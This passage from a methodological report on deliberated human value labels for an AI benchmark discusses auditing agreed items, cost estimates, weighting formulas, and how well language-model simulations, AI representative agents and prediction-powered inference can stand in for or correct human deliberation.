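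Some annotators may only need to think longer. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), people who reflected on how their own background shaped their value judgments worked more slowly and considered other perspectives. They did this alone, so it would be an inexpensive step to try before arranging a group discussion.

### Items on which people already agree

People may agree on an item because none of them knows an important fact, and the plan would leave such items undiscussed. If every worker assumes the dealer could easily sell something else, they will all tell him to obey the ban. The score will be zero, and nobody will learn that changing trades costs a year's income.

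Agreement can also depend on who is answering. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) cites evidence that combined labels match white annotators' opinions better than Black annotators', because few Black annotators take part. If a minority making up 5% of workers sees an item differently from everyone else, about 77% of five-person panels would include none of its members and would be unanimous.

Deliberative polls give little support to the assumption that deliberation mainly changes opinion on evenly split questions. Opinion shifted on 66 of the 72 propositions in the 2021 climate poll, far too many for the changes to be confined to such questions. Of the four initiatives in the Finnish trial, opinion on drug consumption rooms started closest to the middle of the scale and moved least. The Finnish result is weak evidence, because it covers only four initiatives and an average near the middle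 doesn't necessarily mean that people disagreed.

Discussion can also make a majority larger. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) brought the same online juries back to judge similar cases, under new pseudonyms so that members did not realize they had met. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority's view. If that happened on value items, a quick label of 80% might understate support after deliberation, even though the verdict stayed the same.

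The value of discussing an item depends largely on how much the discussion would change people's answers. How much people disagree may be related to this, but researchers have to check.

### Auditing a random sample

The project should also deliberate a random sample of the items on which crowdworkers agreed. For example, if it selects 600 contested items, it could add 100 chosen at random from the other 2,400. Participants should answer privately before and after discussing either kind of item. Otherwise, differences between the crowdworkers and the deliberators would look like effects of deliberation.

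Researchers can't simply average the 700 results, because contested items are overrepresented. Each audited item stands for 24 agreed ones, so it needs 24 times the weight. For any quantity $y_i$ measured on item $i$, the estimated average over the whole benchmark is

$$\bar{Y} = \frac{1}{3000}\left(\sum_{\text{contested}} y_i + 24\sum_{\text{audited}} y_i\right)$$

If discussion moved contested items by an average of 12 percentage points and audited ones by 6, the simple average would be 11.1 points and the weighted average would be 7.2.

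The same formula gives a model's average score against deliberated labels, without using any quick labels. The estimate would be fairly rough, because 100 items represent 80% of the benchmark. If the model's scores on agreed items have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of its overall average would be about 2.4 points.

Researchers can often do better by keeping the quick labels and correcting them. They can score the model against the quick labels on all 2,400 agreed items, then add the average of its deliberated score minus its quick score on the audited items. If those differences have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the standard error falls to about 0.8.

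An audit can estimate how many quick labels are wrong but not identify which ones. If discussion reversed the majority on 5 of the 100 audited items, the best estimate would be 120 reversals among all 2,400, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 270. Even if discussion reversed none, up to about 3% of the agreed items, or roughly 70, could still have the wrong verdict. Some apparent reversals will also be due to chance, especially on items where the true majority is small.

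If most reversals in the audit came from one kind of item, such as dilemmas about business and the environment, the project could send more of those to discussion. It would then need another random sample from the remaining items, because the first audit would no longer represent them.

### What a 20% selection costs

Deliberating 600 of the 3,000 items would cost $144,000 in pay, at $240 per item. The audit and the labels used to choose those items would add to that cost.

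| Step | Items | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quick labels per item | 3,000 | $20,000 |
| Five more labels for the highest-scoring items | 1,200 | $4,000 |
| Deliberation on contested items | 600 | $144,000 |
| Deliberation on the audit sample | 100 | $24,000 |
| Total | | $192,000 |

Pay would be 27% of the $720,000 needed to deliberate every item. With recruitment, preparation, supervision and fixed costs, the project would cost about $557,000 instead of $1,625,000. The total falls by a smaller proportion than pay does because the fixed costs stay the same.

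There is no strong reason to deliberate on exactly 20% of items. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of items in a safety dataset, and predicts more disagreement among people. In the toxicity data used for *Venire*, five raters split three to two on 30% of comments. Dilemmas written to be difficult would probably divide people more often, so selecting only 20% could leave out many contested items.

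A project could instead keep its full $720,000 pay budget and spend almost all of it on the 600 contested items. That would pay for about 30 groups per item and cut the standard error on an evenly split item from 8.9 percentage points to 4.0. But the other 2,400 items would still have quick labels, and the extra groups would not help detect errors in them.

The audit should therefore come first. Organizers could start with 100 contested items and 100 agreed ones, which would cost $48,000 in pay, and compare how far discussion moved each set. If the contested items moved much further, the project could go ahead with selecting items by disagreement score. If both sets moved about equally, the score would be a poor guide, and it would be better to choose the remaining items at random.

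## Predicting deliberated verdicts for items no group discussed

A project that deliberates 700 of its 3,000 items has only quick labels for the other 2,300. If software could learn from the 700 how discussion changes people's answers, it might estimate what people would conclude if they discussed the rest. These estimates would be predicted labels, not deliberated ones.

For item $i$, let $q_i$ be the share of people who favor an action before discussion and $d_i$ the share who favor it afterwards. A predictor estimates

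$$\hat{d}_i = q_i + \hat{s}_i$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted shift. Quick labels already give a cheap, rough estimate of $q_i$. The shift is the valuable part. Predicting no shift at all costs nothing, so any other method has to do better than that.

### Statistical models of the shift

The simplest method is a regression that uses features of an item to predict how discussion would shift opinion on it. These features could include the item's topic, how evenly people divided beforehand, and how many of them knew the main facts. In New Haven, discussion moved opinion much further on the unfamiliar issue than on the familiar one, so familiarity might help predict the size of the shift. But the label also depends on the direction, which familiarity would not help predict, so an item with 60% support could end at 50% or at 70%.

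A small trial might better indicate which way deliberation would shift opinion. Hewitt and colleagues found that ten-minute chats with a language model shifted average opinion in broadly the same direction as full deliberative polls, so the shift after such chats could be another feature for predicting verdicts. Fifty chats could cover a whole topic and would cost about $167 in participant pay.

Noisy quick labels can make a regression look better than it is. Suppose 80% of the public favor an action, but the ten crowdworkers who label it all happen to favor it. When sixty people later discuss that item, support will seem to fall from 100% to about 80%, even if nobody changes their mind. A regression can learn to predict this drop, which makes it more accurate even though discussion didn't cause the drop. Researchers should therefore train it on answers that the same participants gave before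 and after discussing an item.

In the classic averaging model of discussion, each person repeatedly moves to a weighted average of the group's opinions until everyone agrees, though real groups often don't reach consensus. If all members have equal weight, the model also predicts that the group's average won't change. Goyal and colleagues add that many models of opinion change don't explain why people's opinions change position relative to one another.

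A language model could use the text of the item, which a simple regression ignores. Researchers might show it twenty deliberated items, each with its briefing and the answers before and after deliberation, and then ask it to predict the final answers to a new item. With several hundred items, they could fine-tune the model, or train it further, on those examples. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on deliberated verdicts. The closest evidence comes from models that predict individual opinions, judge arguments or simulate participants.

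### Predicting opinions before discussion

Language models can predict individual opinions to some extent. Gudiño-Rosero analyzed the choices of 267 Brazilians who compared pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants, then used characteristics such as age, education and political views to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually did better than assuming that people always choose their own candidate's proposals.

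A model's predictions can make a small sample more useful. The choices of a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%. But the models had already been given other people's choices among the same 67 proposals. A benchmark needs predictions for items no group has discussed, which is harder.

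Giving a model more information about each person may not improve its predictions much. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with the real people on 164 new outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people.

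In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 640 AI personas based on Korean demographic data answered eight policy questions. Within demographic groups, their answers differed from those of real survey respondents by an average of 29 percentage points. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as survey respondents. The best model scored 0.81 on the paper's overall measure, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents (0.82) and below people's own answers (0.89).

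A project that already has ten crowdworkers' answers to an item would therefore gain little from simulating more answers. None of these tests included a discussion, so they provide no evidence that the models can predict how discussion would shift people's answers.

### Predicting which arguments change minds

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models judged each reply separately and were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. New material made replies more persuasive to people, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

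Predicting a group's average is easier than predicting one stranger's reaction because individual mistakes can cancel out, but here they often did not. Half of the replies had worked, but one model predicted that about 80% would and another that only about 33% would. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports a similar problem. Models reproduced the direction of several effects on people's beliefs but did not reliably reproduce their size.

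*Before You Poll with LLMs* tests the simulated shift against a real deliberative poll, the 2019 America in One Room event with 526 participants. A model played each participant using 13 facts about them, such as party, age and income, and answered questions before and after reading a balanced briefing. The main comparison uses five questions about supporters of the other party, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, where a negative shift means less hostility.

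| | Average shift | Distance from the human shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| Predicting no change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

Predicting no change would have been at least as accurate as any of the five models. DeepSeek came close to that accuracy only because its answers hardly moved. GPT-5.1's answers moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 policy questions, but on four of the five questions about the other party.

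The researchers also replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as gardening and the history of pasta. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both still shifted by −0.75, more than three times as far as the real participants did after a weekend of deliberation. A large part of a simulated shift can therefore be unrelated to the arguments.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* suggests running a small real poll first and using it to rescale a model's shifts. If the shifts were always five times too large, dividing them by five would correct them. Rescaling helps much less when the shifts go in the right direction on some questions and the wrong direction on others.

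The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they received only the briefing while the real participants also talked to one another and to experts. But the predictions used to label a benchmark need to capture the effect of the whole process.

### Simulating the whole discussion

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* added a discussion and used several newer models, including two versions of GPT-6. The researchers built 498 agents from survey records of South Korea's 2017 reactor poll, giving each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side.

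| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

Every simulation ended with a majority for stopping construction, while the real panel favored resuming it. A prediction that the panel's first answers would not change would have been off by 2.2 percentage points on the final share, compared with 10.1 points for the closest simulation.

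Part of that error comes from the models' wrong starting points, so a fairer method would add each model's shift to the panel's real starting share. Only one of the six models would then have beaten a prediction of no change. It shifted by +1.9 points, close to the panel's +2.2, but with six models and one poll this could easily be luck. The other five shifts ranged from −46 to +6 points.

Much of the movement did not depend on discussion. When each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, the final shares differed from those of the debating groups by at most 9 points. The researchers also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its stated source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. When it was attributed to the agent itself, 81% to 93% switched.

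*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) measures whether AI agents' preferences become more consistent with their reasons, using the index that Niemeyer and colleagues developed for human groups. In 1,980 simulations, also reported in *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of five agents answered surveys on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the simulations, the agents also held a discussion. When they were given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their consistency rose by 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies.

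The agents started with about a third of the human participants' diversity of views. Their views then diverged slightly, while the people's views had moved closer together. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles based on human participants' answers. This made the agents more diverse than the human groups, but their consistency did not improve.

These simulations did not test whether agents reach the same verdicts as people, so they are only indirect evidence about labels. They suggest that practical questions are safer to simulate than moral ones. Consistency rose most on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on questions about Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

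### AI agents that deliberate for named people

On the Habermolt platform, each AI agent represents a real user. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, it joins open deliberations on topics its notes cover, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, and ranks statements that agents have proposed for the whole group. The platform uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, as the Habermas Machine does. Users can correct their agent's work at any time, and a weekly email shows them one action that may misrepresent them.

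In principle, a single interview could contribute to thousands of items. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Users rarely stepped in, and only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion.

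Similarity is an imperfect test of accuracy, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. *Habermolt* also does not compare the agents' opinions with what users would have said after a discussion, or establish whether the process changes users' minds. Even an agent that perfectly reported what its user thought at the interview would be giving a quick answer rather than a deliberated one.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write critiques of a group's draft on behalf of its members, which is one step of the Habermas Machine's procedure. Their data came from 1,662 rounds with 2,290 people. They tested the models on people and questions that were both absent from training, which is a good test of transfer. When the models' critiques replaced everyone's own, participants' expected agreement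 with the revised statement hardly changed.

However, a language model estimated that expected agreement, and nobody asked the participants, who normally rank the statements themselves. The substitutes in this experiment also needed each person's written opinion on the question, so they would save only part of the work.

### Correcting an average with a deliberated sample

Even a biased predictor can be useful if researchers want only an average. Prediction-powered inference combines predictions for every item with deliberated answers for a random sample of them. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply the method to survey respondents, and it works the same way for benchmark items. Let $f_i$ be the predicted share for item $i$, $N$ the number of items, and $S$ a random sample of $n$ deliberated items. The corrected average is

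$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(d_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the predicted share in favor averages 0.62 over all items. In the deliberated sample, the predictions average 0.60 but the participants' answers average 0.54. The predictions average 0.06 too high on the sample, so the corrected average for all items is 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56.

The sample's own average, 0.54, would also be a reasonable estimate. The method raises it to 0.56 because the predictions suggest that the sampled items happened to have slightly less support than usual.

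The correction removes the predictor's average bias, however large, because the sample measures it. Better predictions make the result more precise. Suppose deliberated shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across items, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 12. With 200 deliberated items, the standard error is 1.4 points without the predictions and 0.85 with them. Matching that precision without predictions would take about 360 more deliberated items, costing about $170,000.

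Real gains may be smaller. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two US surveys, using predictions based on characteristics such as age and education. Conventional statistical predictors improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by 7% to 12% would have, and language models helped less. Benchmark items should be easier to predict than these survey outcomes, because the quick label is probably a good guide to the deliberated one. The earlier plan to correct quick labels with an audit uses the same method, with the quick labels as the predictions.

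As in the audit, the deliberated sample has to be random or suitably weighted. Researchers also shouldn't measure a predictor's errors on the items they trained it on, because the errors will look too small. One solution is to divide the deliberated items into five parts, train on four, measure the errors on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing once.

If prediction errors vary more on some kinds of items than on others, researchers should have groups deliberate on more items of those kinds. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human answers among questions before collecting any answers.

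Individual labels are still unreliable. Subtracting 0.06 from every prediction would make the predictions right on average. But with errors of 12 points, an item predicted at 0.62 could easily get a deliberated share anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.80, so a developer would not know which side had the majority.

Comparisons between groups can also be wrong when the overall average is right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a model's errors differ by political affiliation. If the model overstates support by 5 points in one party and understates it by 5 in another party of equal size, the errors cancel in the overall average, but the gap between the parties is off by 10 points.

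### Judging models against labels made by models

If a language model predicts the labels, the benchmark partly measures how closely other models resemble that one. Suppose 80% of people would favor an action after discussion, but the predictor and the model being tested both predict 65%. Under SimBench's basic formula, the tested model would score 100 against the predicted label but only 50 against the people's answers.

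Averaging the predictions of models from several companies would help only if their mistakes differed, and the evidence suggests they often don't. Chen and colleagues found that, on ChangeMyView, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. In Flechtner's simulations, groups that mixed models from different companies still started with only about half the human diversity.

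A regression that uses only human answers and simple features of the items avoids most of this problem. If a project does use a language model as its predictor, it can apply prediction-powered inference to each tested model's score. Here is an invented example in which model A is closely related to the predictor:

| | Predicted labels, all items | Predicted labels, deliberated sample | Deliberated labels, same sample | Corrected score |
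|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 81 | 66 | 65 |
| Model B | 72 | 72 | 70 | 70 |

Model A scores higher than the other model against the predicted labels but lower after the correction. Each tested model needs its own correction, because some will share more of the predictor's mistakes than others. The correction applies only to average scores, so the predicted labels remain unreliable for judging whether a model got a particular dilemma right.

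### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark should mark every predicted label as predicted and publish the tests of the predictor that produced it. The most important test is on new topics. If researchers hold out individual items at random, the test items will closely resemble the training items. A predictor might learn that people usually move toward obeying environmental rules, do well on the pesticide dealer's dilemma, and then fail on dilemmas about caring for parents. In the 3,000-item plan, researchers could build each set of items around one topic, train on 96 of the 120 sets, and test on the other 24. The predictor would do better on new topics if groups deliberated a few items from every topic rather than many items from a few topics.

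The benchmark should also report how much the predictor improves on assuming no change:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat{d}_i)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - q_i)^2}$$

A score of 0 means the predictor is no better than the pre-discussion answers, and a negative score means it is worse. Noise in the deliberated labels limits how high the score can go. If discussion typically moves opinion by 8 points and the labels have a standard error of 9 points, a perfect predictor would score only about 0.44. Researchers should estimate this limit and publish it with the score.

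Each predicted label also needs an uncertainty interval. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 90% of the 90% intervals will contain the share that the whole population would reach after discussion. Researchers can check this only against noisy labels, so they have to allow for the noise. If the predictor's typical error is 6 points and the labels have a standard error of 9, predictions and labels will typically differ by about 11 points.

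A model can predict the average answer accurately but the spread of answers badly. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) recommends checking the two separately, and testing the exact procedure instead of relying on the model's reputation. Benchmark developers should therefore repeat the tests when they change the model or prompt.

Finally, the benchmark should report errors for different groups of people. In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college graduates better than those of people without a degree. Each item would have about ten deliberators with no education beyond high school, too few to test the prediction for that item. But across 200 held-out items, that group would provide about 2,000 answers, enough to show whether the predictions for them are consistently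 several points too high or too low.
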